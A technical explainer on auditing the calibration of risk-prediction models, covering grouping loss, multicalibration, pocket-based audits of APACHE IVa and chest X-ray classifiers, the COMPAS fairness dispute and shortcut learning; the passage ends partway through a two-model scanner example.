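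A model can contradict itself and still be calibrated. Suppose half the items are A, and a model gives a probability of 0 or 1 for "is it A?" and is always right, but gives 0.5 for "is it not A?" every time. Its answers to each question are perfectly calibrated, although the two probabilities for an item never add up to 1. An audit that only counted contradictions would fail this model.

For models that score patients, borrowers or defendants, the most important limit is that predictions alone can never show that a single probability is wrong. A hospital's risk model usually gives each patient one probability for one outcome, and some set of outcomes would always fit those probabilities. Comparing it with a second model for the same outcome helps a little. If one model gives every patient 20% and the other gives every patient 50%, at least one is wrong, and their errors average at least 15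 percentage points. But the predictions alone won't show whether both models overestimate the risk in the same way, or whether patients' outcomes have improved while the scores stayed the same.

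## Which errors cancel out in an overall calibration figure?

If a score is too high for some of the cases that receive it and too low for others, the errors can cancel, and a calibration check then won't detect them. Recalibration can't separate these cases because it uses only the score.

### Grouping loss

In the earlier example, the two-level model gives 200 of the 1,000 patients a risk of 40%, and 80 of them have the complication. Of those 200 patients, 100 could have a true risk of 70% and the other 100 a true risk of 10%. The expected number of complications would still be 70 + 10 = 80, so the model would still be perfectly calibrated, and its AUC would still be 0.83 and its Brier score 0.0675. Yet the prediction for each of the 200 patients would be wrong by 30 percentage points.

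These errors affect treatment. A doctor with a 20% threshold would treat all 200 patients, including 100 whose real risk is 10%. A doctor with a 50% threshold would treat nobody and miss 100 patients whose real risk is 70%.

Grouping loss measures this kind of error. Let S be a case's score, C the frequency of the outcome among all cases with that score, Q the case's true risk and Y its outcome. The gap between score and outcome is the sum (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y). If one squares this sum and averages over all cases, the cross terms vanish, because Q averages to C among cases with the same score and Y averages to Q among cases with the same features. That leaves

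Brier score = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

Here E[(S − C)²] is the calibration error, E[(C − Q)²] is the grouping loss, and E[Q(1 − Q)] is the irreducible loss, which remains even if every prediction equals the true risk. If the 800 patients who were given 2.5% all have that true risk, the example gives:

calibration error = 0

grouping loss = 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018

irreducible loss = 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.0495

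The total is 0.0675. It would be the same if all 200 high-scoring patients really had a 40% risk, but then the grouping loss would be zero and the irreducible loss 0.0675. Murphy's decomposition doesn't distinguish between the two cases. This is why *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) says that a proper score can rank models but can't show whether the best of them is good enough to use. A Brier score of 0.15 may be the best achievable, or almost all of it may come from errors that a better model would avoid.

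### Estimating a lower bound

Nobody knows a patient's true risk, so an auditor can't compute the grouping loss directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound instead. If patients with the same score differ in true risk, then dividing them by their features should produce regions with different outcome frequencies. The variance between regions is part of the grouping loss, and the variance inside each region is the rest. Their method has four steps:

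1. Sort the cases into bins by score.
2. In each bin, use half the cases to fit a decision tree that divides them by their features into regions with different outcome frequencies.
3. With the other half, compute the frequency in each region and the variance of these frequencies around the bin's average.
4. Subtract the variance that comes from sampling noise, and the variance that arises because a bin mixes cases with different scores.

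In the example, a tree might split the 200 patients on a feature that separates them imperfectly, putting 80 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the low-risk ones in one region and the rest in the other. The complication rates in the two regions would be 58% and 22%, and the estimated bound would be 0.2 × 0.18² = 0.0065, about a third of the true grouping loss.

The corrections in the last step are large. If all 200 patients had a true risk of 40% and the auditor divided them at random into twenty regions of ten, the uncorrected figure would average about 0.0046 instead of zero. Binning also makes the grouping loss look larger and the calibration error look smaller.

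Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image-recognition networks on 30,000 pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as paintings, toys and origami. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, even after isotonic recalibration. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny was well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some kinds of picture and underconfident on others. The networks had little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those used in training. Similarly, a language model that assigned questions to topics had grouping loss on five topics it had not seen in training but showed no sign of it on five that it had. Because the estimate is a lower bound, a high value is a reason to reject a model, but a model with a low value may still have substantial grouping loss.

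### Errors that follow a known variable

An auditor who suspects that a particular variable matters can check it directly. Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, group cases by a variable such as age instead of by score. Their measure uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the class it predicts:

variable-based calibration error = E |P(prediction correct | V) − E[confidence | V]|

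where V is the chosen variable. In practice the auditor estimates it in the same way as the binned ECE, but with bins of age instead of score.

For a yes-or-no outcome, this error can be as high as 0.25 when the ordinary ECE is zero. In an extreme case, a model has 75% confidence in every prediction but is always right about the younger half of the patients and right half the time about the older half. It is right 75% of the time overall, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence is off by 25 points at every age. With many classes, the limit approaches 0.5. The error by age can also be zero when the ECE is large, so neither figure can replace the other. Kelly and Smyth prove that the two are equal if the model errs in the same direction at every score and at every value of the variable.

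Overconfidence about some people can cancel out underconfidence about others in an overall calibration figure. This happened when Kelly and Smyth recalibrated a neural network that predicts from 1994 US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The original network was overconfident at every age, and its expected calibration error (ECE) and its calibration error by age were both 20.67%. A standard recalibration method cut the ECE to 1.65% but left the error by age at 9.59%, because the network was now overconfident about people aged 35 to 65 and underconfident about everyone else. Kelly and Smyth then recalibrated separately within age ranges chosen by a decision tree, which cut the error by age to 2.11% without raising the ECE or lowering the accuracy.

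The effect was smaller in a model of cardiovascular disease, tested on 15,000 patients. After Platt scaling, its ECE was 0.74% and its error by age was 2.04%, but it was still underconfident by five points or more for the youngest patients and overconfident for older ones. In both cases, the training and test records came from the same dataset. So although Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss mainly in unfamiliar data, an auditor can't assume that familiar data are free of it.

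Kelly and Smyth examine one variable at a time. If a model overestimates the risk of 60-year-old men and underestimates that of 60-year-old women, the errors can cancel out in a check by age alone.

### Hidden groups

Often nobody knows which variable to check. Researchers in medical imaging call one form of this problem hidden stratification. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 paper by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues for the term. A single label, such as fluid around the lung, can cover images that look quite different. A classifier may do well on the common kinds and badly on a rare one that no column in the dataset identifies, and the rare kind has too few images to change the average much.

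Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for unnamed groups in the answers of language models. For each question they recorded the model's confidence, the outcome (usually whether its answer was right) and its internal representation of the question. They trained a small network to arrange the questions on a map, and estimated the local error at each point by averaging the outcome minus the confidence over nearby questions. The training favours maps on which these averages are far from zero, which separates overconfident answers from underconfident ones. It also penalises neighbourhoods with too few questions, since otherwise the network could place each question far from the others, and chance differences would look like a pattern.

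Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tried the method on 10,000 simulated cases in three clusters. The model was overconfident in one cluster, underconfident in another and calibrated in the third. The overall calibration curve looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates of local error had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

They then studied twelve base models (language models before the further training that turns them into assistants) from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. The four tests were two sets of general exam questions, one set of medical exam questions, and a task of predicting which of two replies a person preferred. They learned each map on 80% of the data, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the last 10%. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and test, the calibration error in the worse of the overconfident and underconfident regions was at least 0.06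 higher than the overall error. In those combinations, the worse region held an average of 41% of the test cases, so the errors were not confined to rare questions.

In other combinations the models were overconfident about nearly everything, which an ordinary calibration curve can detect. In several model families, the local errors varied more in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve faster in some subjects than in others, but they did not test this, and their method doesn't explain why a region is badly calibrated.

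### What multicalibration guarantees

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 as a stricter requirement that prevents errors from cancelling between groups. The auditor or developer chooses a family of groups, which may overlap, such as women, people over 67 and residents of a certain district. A model f is multicalibrated for that family if

E[Y | f(X) = v, X in G] = v for every group G in the family and every score v

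Among women given a 40% risk, 40% must have the outcome, and the same must hold for people over 67 and every other group on the list. If the 100 patients with a 70% risk in the example all have diabetes and the other 100 don't, a list that includes people with diabetes exposes the error, because 70% of the patients with diabetes who were given 40% have the complication. The model passes if every group on the list contains equal numbers of the two kinds of patient. If the list included every possible group, only the true risks would pass, which amounts to strong calibration.

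The value of the guarantee therefore depends on which groups are listed. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) constructs populations in which the prediction errors add up to exactly zero within each block of cases. Any group made up of whole blocks looks perfectly calibrated, so only a group that includes just part of a block can reveal an error.

Multicalibration also takes more data than ordinary calibration. To keep the error to at most ε, a developer needs about 1/ε² cases for ordinary calibration, because predicting a well-estimated base rate for every case is enough. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ cases, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.05 takes 400 cases for calibration and 8,000 for multicalibration.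 An error of 0.01 takes 10,000 cases for calibration and a million for multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original multicalibration algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷ cases.

The known methods that achieve 1/ε³ choose some predictions at random, so the same patient could get different scores on two runs, which a hospital might find hard to accept. For a fixed list of groups, the rate is again 1/ε². The developer can divide the population into cells by which groups each person belongs to and predict the average outcome in each cell. But ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 cells, and each needs enough cases for a reliable average.

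### When correcting for groups helps

A developer can usually pursue multicalibration without retraining the model. A typical algorithm looks for a group and a score at which predictions and outcomes differ on average, shifts those predictions, and repeats until no large difference remains. In the example, it would raise the prediction for patients with diabetes from 40% to 70% and lower it for the others to 10%, reducing the Brier score from 0.0675 to 0.0495.

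The benefit of correcting for a variable such as age or length depends on whether the errors differ between groups. Kelly and Smyth also studied a model that judges whether restaurant and shop reviews are positive. Its confidence was too high for reviews of every length, and its average error across lengths was 1.93%. Standard recalibration cut this to 0.37%, and correcting for length as well lowered it only to 0.23%. In the census data, the direction of the remaining error depended on age, and correcting for age removed more than three quarters of that error.

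Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found the same relation in language models. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved overall calibration but often worsened it on questions where it had been good. Corrections based on the local errors improved calibration in both overconfident and underconfident regions, and their advantage over isotonic regression was larger when the local errors varied more.

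Small groups make any such correction difficult. Derhake, Devic and colleagues, in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, note earlier evidence that the group with the worst calibration error is often small. A small group has few cases from which to estimate the correction, and part of its apparent error may be due to chance.

### Whether anyone can audit multicalibration

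An auditor can check a model's calibration in each listed group if the groups are large enough. But Derhake and colleagues proved that in some cases, even with only two groups, no amount of data is enough to measure how far the model is from being multicalibrated. This distance is the smallest average change in the model's predictions that would make it multicalibrated.

The proof uses three equally common types of patient, with true risks of 80%, 20% and 80%. Group A consists of types 1 and 2, and group B of types 2 and 3. The model predicts a 50% risk for everyone. The average true risk is also 50% in each group, so the model's distance from multicalibration is zero.

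If the true risk of type 3 is instead 80.1%, the average in group B rises to 50.05%. A model that gives everyone in group B the same score must then use 50.05%, while one that gives everyone in group A the same score must use 50%. Type 2 belongs to both groups, so no model can do both. Only the true risks now satisfy the definition in both groups, and they differ from the model's predictions by 30 points on average. The distance therefore jumps from 0 to 0.3, as it would however small the increase in risk. No finite sample can establish that a risk is exactly 80%, so no auditor can tell which distance applies.

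The jump matters less in practice than it looks, because the error in group B is only 0.05 points. An auditor could instead take the largest calibration error in any group, weighted by the group's size. Derhake and colleagues show that this figure changes only gradually with the true risks, so it doesn't jump. But a small value doesn't mean that a small adjustment would make the model multicalibrated.

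They also propose a smoothed distance that avoids the jump, and prove that it is equivalent to adding every intersection of the listed groups to the family. In the example, the intersection of A and B is type 2, whose 20% risk the model puts at 50%, so the errors that cancelled within each group become visible. Checking intersections is feasible with few groups, but k groups can have about 2ᵏ intersections. The number of cases needed can grow as fast as 2 to the power k/2, which is on the order of a million for 40 groups.

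### Learning where to look

Modenesi and colleagues designed an audit that doesn't need a list of groups. It divides cases into what they call pockets, sets of cases whose features predict the outcome in similar ways. It then checks whether the model's predictions in each pocket are too high or too low on average, and whether that error differs between demographic groups within the pocket.

They split the data at random into a development sample (40%), used to fit models where necessary, a discovery sample (30%), used to find the pockets, and an audit sample (30%), used to test them. If patients from the same hospital resemble each other, whole hospitals go into one sample or another. The audit then proceeds as follows:

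1. On the discovery sample, the auditor trains a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict the outcome. Two patients count as similar if many trees place them in the same final branch.
2. The auditor links each patient to the most similar others and uses a clustering method to divide the resulting network into pockets, choosing a level of detail that should leave enough cases in each pocket for a test.
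3. A second map groups patients by their features, weighted by how strongly each one predicts the outcome in a linear model. It catches errors that follow a single strong predictor, which the forest tends to blur.
4. The auditor fixes the rules for both maps and assigns the patients in the audit sample to pockets. The forest map leaves out patients who resemble no pocket or fit two about equally well.
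5. For each pocket with enough data, the auditor computes the average of prediction minus outcome, with a confidence interval wide enough to allow for the number of pockets tested. If the interval excludes zero, the auditor flags the pocket.

To be tested, a pocket needs at least 100 audit cases and, for a yes-or-no outcome, at least ten expected events and ten expected non-events. Neither map uses race, sex or the model's errors as an input. An auditor can therefore use the same pockets to compare several models, and needs only each model's predictions, not its code.

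### How well the audit finds planted errors

Modenesi and colleagues tested the audit on simulated data with known errors. In 17 scenarios, they planted an error for one demographic group in part of the data. They scored the audit by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the audit flags most of the affected cases and few others. The combined audit, which uses both maps, scored 0.17 to 0.35 higher than the strongest alternative way of grouping cases in 15 scenarios. It scored lower in one. In the other, many pockets had too few cases from too few hospitals, and the difference was too small to tell which method did better. The alternatives didn't include published systems for finding such groups, so the result shows that the pockets are useful but not that the audit is the best available.

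In 15 further scenarios, they planted an error that affected everyone in one region of the data. The combined audit beat every alternative in 12 of these scenarios when the error was small, but in only 8 when they doubled it. The table gives the F1 scores for the scenarios with a yes-or-no outcome and an error of five percentage points.

| Where the error lies | Combined audit | Groups built from the model's errors | Best other grouping |
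|---|---|---|---|
| On a feature that predicts risk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| The same, with cases clustered in 150 units | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Opposite errors that cancel overall | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| On a feature unrelated to the outcome | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| On one end of a feature that raises risk at both ends | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

The audit does well when errors cancel out, which is where overall checks fail most completely. Across these scenarios, a test of the overall average raised an alarm in at most 0.7% of runs. The audit does less well when an error is tied to a feature unrelated to risk. The forest forms pockets by separating patients who differ in risk, so such an error is spread over many pockets and diluted in each. Grouping patients by the model's own errors can reveal it, as the method of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar might, but the groups have to be rebuilt for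 every model.

When no error was planted, the combined audit raised a false alarm in about 5% of runs or fewer in nearly all designs. The exception was the test for local errors with cases clustered in 150 units of unequal size, which raised a false alarm in 9.1% of runs. An audit of patients from a limited number of hospitals therefore needs a stricter standard before it reports a local error.

### APACHE IVa and two chest X-ray classifiers

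Intensive care units use APACHE IVa, a severity score, to predict deaths in hospital and compare their results. Modenesi and colleagues audited it on 20,923 stays in 40 US hospitals, none of which had contributed to the pockets. On average, the score overestimated the risk of death by 2.9 percentage points, but the error was not uniform.

| Pocket | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Error in points (interval) |
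|---|---|---|---|
| All stays | 11.0% | 8.1% | +2.9 (0.9 to 4.8) |
| Low risk, half of all stays | 5.4% | 2.4% | +3.0 (1.9 to 4.2) |
| Mostly ventilated patients | 21.2% | 16.9% | +4.3 (0.03 to 8.5) |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | +0.2 (−1.7 to 2.2) |

They could not test a fourth pocket, neurological patients, because one hospital accounted for more than a fifth of its stays. They added this analysis after using the same audit sample for another purpose, and they call it exploratory. Under the stricter standard for clustered data, the finding for low-risk patients holds but the one for ventilated patients does not.

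The pockets show why an overall correction could mislead. Multiplying every prediction by 8.1/11.0 would correct the average prediction. But it would leave the low-risk pocket at about 4.0%, still well above the observed 2.4%, and lower the moderate-risk pocket to about 4.2%, below the observed 5.4%. The corrected score would pass an overall check because its errors cancel.

Two public chest X-ray classifiers already had errors that cancel out in the overall average. Modenesi and colleagues recalibrated both to predict whether a radiologist's report mentioned fluid around the lung, and audited them on 9,241 patients, with one image each. The reports mentioned fluid for 3.9% of the patients, and both classifiers predicted 4.0% on average. But in one pocket of 257 images, their predictions were too low by 28 and 23 percentage points. For the worse classifier, that pocket alone lowers the overall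 average by almost 0.8 points, and predictions that are too high elsewhere make up for it. In another pocket, with 4% of the images, the predictions were too high by 8 and 5 points. Nearly all the discovery images in that pocket were taken from front to back rather than back to front. Modenesi and colleagues saw similar offsetting errors in synthetic data from an algorithm that selects patients for extra care.

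### Why an unflagged pocket may still be miscalibrated

An auditor flags a pocket only if the data rule out an average error of zero. When a pocket has few cases, the data may not rule out zero or a large error. In the pocket where both X-ray classifiers underestimated the most, the shortfall was about 12 points greater for women than for men, but the interval ran from 31 points greater to 8 points smaller. Because that interval included zero, the gap was not flagged, even though the estimate was large. In the forest map, 53% of the women's images and 41% of the men's were in pockets with too little data to compare the sexes, or in no pocket at all.

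To make the absence of flags informative, Modenesi and colleagues also report the share of cases in pockets where the interval rules out errors above a chosen size. For a model that predicts whether patients with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days, they compared Black and white patients in 20 pockets and flagged none. But only 9% of Black patients' hospital stays were in pockets where they could rule out a gap of more than five percentage points, and only 42% were in pockets where they could rule out a gap of more than ten. The overall risk of returning was 11.4%, so for most of these stays the audit had not excluded a gap nearly as large as the risk.

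Even a narrow interval around zero limits only the average error in a pocket. If the 100 patients with a 70% risk and the 100 with a 10% risk fall into the same pocket, predicting 40% for all of them gives an average error of zero. Modenesi and colleagues simulated models that were wrong about every case but right on average in each pocket. When the cases were independent, each map raised an alarm in at most 3.3% of runs.

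## Does calibration within each group rule out unfair treatment?

An auditor who checks calibration separately for men and women, or for Black and white defendants, is usually testing fairness as well as accuracy. In this sense, calibration requires people with the same score to have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | score = s, group 1) = P(Y = 1 | score = s, group 2) for every score s

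*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires this shared frequency to equal the score, and explains why the condition counts as fair. If a score of 40% meant a 50% risk for men and a 30% risk for women, a judge would have a reason to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. A score calibrated within each group gives no such reason. Multicalibration extends the same condition to more groups, which can overlap.

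### What the check can catch

Scores are often miscalibrated within groups because the developer left group membership out of the model. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from age and body mass index, using a survey of about 15,000 US adults. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so the model underestimated their risk. A doctor who used it to screen everyone with an estimated risk of at least 1.5% would in effect screen white patients whose actual risk was at least about 1%, but Asian patients only if their actual risk was at least about 3%.

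COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that many US courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, has the same problem with sex. In Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a judge who detains everyone above a fixed score holds women to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier version of the same paper, note that Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and that the state's supreme court approved this because it makes the scores more accurate. The 2023 version adds that scores specific to a race or sex might encourage false beliefs about innate differences or reduce trust in the courts, and that the law sometimes forbids them.

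### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

Critics of a calibrated score usually object to how its errors are distributed between groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome who score above the threshold. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome who score below it. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, every defendant scores either 80% or 20%, both scores are calibrated within each group, and the threshold is 50%.

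| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% | 500, of whom 400 reoffend | 200, of whom 160 reoffend |
| Score of 20% | 500, of whom 100 reoffend | 800, of whom 160 reoffend |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 6% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 160/320 = 50% |

Each score means the same risk in both groups. Yet among people who will not reoffend, those in group one are more than three times as likely to be classified as high risk.

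Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traces the conflict to one equation. Let p be a group's base rate, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of people above the threshold who have the outcome. True positives make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each of them. Dividing by the share of the group without the outcome gives

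FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example, PPV is 80% in both groups. If group two also had a false negative rate of 20%, its false positive rate would be 0.32/0.68 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 9%, still less than half of group one's. So when two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, at least one of their error rates must differ, unless PPV is 1. In that case nobody above the threshold is a false positive, and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

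Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related theorem that doesn't depend on a threshold. It concerns three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people with the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people without it. The score in the example fails the last two, since the group averages are 68% and 50% among people who reoffend, and 32% and 24% among those who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available facts predict every outcome perfectly.

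A little algebra shows why. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate p. If a is the average score of people with the outcome and b that of people without it, then pa + (1 − p)b = p, so

b = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)

Two groups with different base rates can share the same a and b only if a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. Giving everyone the base rate as their score, for example, meets all three. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximate fairness doesn't avoid the conflict, because a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

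### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to a public argument about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. The figures below come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts scores of 5 or more as higher risk.

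| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those scored 4 or less | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that people labelled higher risk reoffended about equally often in both groups, and that unequal error rates naturally result from applying an unbiased rule to groups with different scores. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race. They tested calibration at each score, while Northpointe compared positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people above a threshold who reoffended. A calibrated score can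 have unequal PPVs if the people above the threshold mostly score 9 in one group and mostly score 5 in the other. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly met both criteria.

ProPublica answered that the system looks different to a defendant than to a judge, and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman as saying that even a calibrated system can be unfair to different groups. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had a higher-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. ProPublica also objected that COMPAS put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk category when only 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did. This objection is weak because perfectly calibrated scores can produce the same kind of mismatch, as in group two of the example, where 20% of people count as high risk and 32% reoffend.

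Criminal history explains part of the gap in false positives. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

She argues that the gap matters wherever a high score brings a harsher penalty. Suppose a higher-risk score adds 12 months to a sentence. Among people who will not reoffend, Black defendants would then serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants (12 × (0.45 − 0.23)). Among people who will reoffend, the difference would be about 2.4 months. If courts used the same scores to offer help, such as closer support after release, the gap would favor Black defendants.

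Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while holding PPV at 59%, would raise Black defendants' false negative rate from 28% to about 70%. She prefers, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ between the groups, for instance by using a different cut-off for each.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mishandled a cut-off on screening dates, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes the base rates and PPVs but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity at the centre of the dispute remains.

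### How a calibrated score can exclude people

Northpointe, like Flores and colleagues, used predictive parity and calibration to defend a score. But a lender can use calibration to hide discrimination. Suppose half the loan applicants in a district have a 5% risk of default and the other half, who have lower incomes, have a 35% risk. A lender who ignores income and looks only at the address gives everyone in the district a score of 20%. The score is calibrated, because 20% of the applicants would default. With a cut-off of 15%, the lender rejects them all, including the half whose risk is 5%.

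In a second district, one applicant in six has a 35% risk of default and the others have a 5% risk. Everyone there gets a score of 10%, which is calibrated, and the lender approves them all. If Black and white applicants within each district default at the same rate, the scores are also calibrated by race. But if most Black applicants live in the first district, the lender rejects most of them while approving people in the second district who are seven times as likely to default as some of the applicants it rejects.

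The example follows one by Corbett-Davies and Goel, who compare it to redlining, the illegal practice in which US banks refused loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. A lender who does this loses profitable customers. Corbett-Davies and Goel class it as discrimination even if it results from inexperience rather than malice. In the terms of the previous section, the lender has created grouping loss by discarding information.

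The same method can also favor a group. If the average risk among white defendants is below the threshold for detention, giving each of them that average as a score keeps the score calibrated and puts all of them below the threshold, including any who are dangerous.

Reporting only broad categories can hide unequal thresholds too. Suppose a court detains everyone labelled "high" and releases everyone labelled "low":

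| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "high" | half at 40% risk, half at 60% | all at 50% |
| Labelled "low" | all at 20% | one third at 40%, two thirds at 10% |

In both groups, people labeled "high" have an average risk of 50% and people labeled "low" have an average risk of 20%, so the labels are calibrated within each group. Yet the court detains people in group A who have a 40% risk and releases people in group B who have the same risk.

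*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that such manipulation can't be detected from scores and outcomes alone. In the lending example, an auditor who also has the applicants' incomes can find it by checking calibration at each income level. Citing work by Barocas and colleagues, the same survey says that a model often satisfies calibration by default if its inputs contain enough information to predict group membership. Passing the check may therefore require little change to existing practice.

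### The argument for one threshold, and the replies

Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a decision-maker should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. If the costs and benefits of a decision are the same for everyone, this rule gives the best expected result for each person. The rule usually produces unequal error rates across groups, because groups differ in how many members are well above or below the threshold.

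In the diabetes study, doctors using a model that includes race and a threshold of 1.5% would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. The false positive rates would be 79% and 67%. Doctors could screen 75% of both groups by using thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans, but they would then miss some Asian American patients who should have the test and test some white patients who don't need it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every possible set of risk distributions, the best policy has unequal false positive rates.

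Making a model worse can lower its false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted a model of violent reoffending to the Broward County data, with a detention threshold of 25%. They then averaged high and low risk scores together for Black defendants until the group's false positive rate matched that of white defendants. This reduced the AUC for Black defendants from 0.76 to 0.57, so a court using the scores would be choosing which of them to detain almost at random.

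The false positive rate can also fall because of whom the police arrest. In group one of the first example, 100 of the 500 people who don't reoffend score high. If police arrested another 500 people for minor offences, and all of them scored low and none reoffended, the rate would drop from 20% to 10%, although nobody with a high score would be better off.

These are strong reasons not to require equal error rates by law, as a failed 2019 Idaho bill would have done for pretrial risk tools. Even so, as Chouldechova points out, people who would never have reoffended bear more of the burden if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. An accurate model with a single threshold does not remove that burden, and whether society should accept it is a moral question.

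The argument also depends on assumptions that often fail. Detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such differences can justify different thresholds. They also regard errors in the recorded outcome, such as those that arise when arrests are used to measure crime, as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair models. A single threshold is also only as fair as the scores it is applied to. The lender in the example applied the same 15% cut-off to everyone, so the rule protects applicants only if the lender also uses the relevant information it has.

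### What to report for each group

Corbett-Davies and Goel want discussions of fairness to start from real consequences, such as how many people a court jails, how public safety changes, or how a lending programme affects a community over time. They also want to separate estimating risk from choosing a threshold, which is a policy decision.

An auditor should therefore report each group's calibration curve on the finest scale available, since broad categories can hide unequal thresholds. The report should also show how many people in each group the proposed threshold would affect, and put error rates next to base rates. A higher false positive rate may mean that a group faces a lower threshold or that more of its members are at high risk, and an auditor can't tell which from the error rate alone.

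In the lending example, the auditor should also check calibration by each fact that the developer had but left out, such as income. If the errors are large, the auditor can refit the model with that fact included and count how many people in each group would get a different decision.

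## Can a model pass every check while deciding for the wrong reason?

The hidden errors described so far are present in the audit data, and an auditor who compares the right groups can find them. But a model that relies on a misleading cue may make no unusual errors until someone uses it in a different setting. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. In one of its examples, a network recognises cows in a field but not on a beach because it relies on the grass. Researchers also call the cue itself, here the grass, a shortcut.

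### Two models with the same scores

Suppose a hospital tests two models that predict a disease from a scan. Model A gives a risk of 80% if the scan shows a lesion and 20% if it doesn't. Model B uses only a tag that one of the hospital's scanners prints in the corner of the image. It gives 80% if the tag is there and 20% if it isn't. The tag predicts the disease because staff send most of the sicker patients to that scanner.

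In the audit data, each cue is present in half the scans. The disease is present in 80% of patients with a given cue and 20% of those without it. Both models are therefore perfectly calibrated, and both classify 80% of patients correctly at a threshold of 0.5. A randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the two tie with probability 0.32, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

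A second hospital has the same base rate of one half and the same relationship between lesions and the disease. But its staff assign patients to scanners at random, so the tag is unrelated to the disease.

| | Model A, both hospitals | Model B, first hospital | Model B, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
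| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

At the second hospital, model B does worse than forecasting 50% for everyone, which would have a Brier score of 0.25. Recalibrating model B there would make it forecast 50% for everyone.

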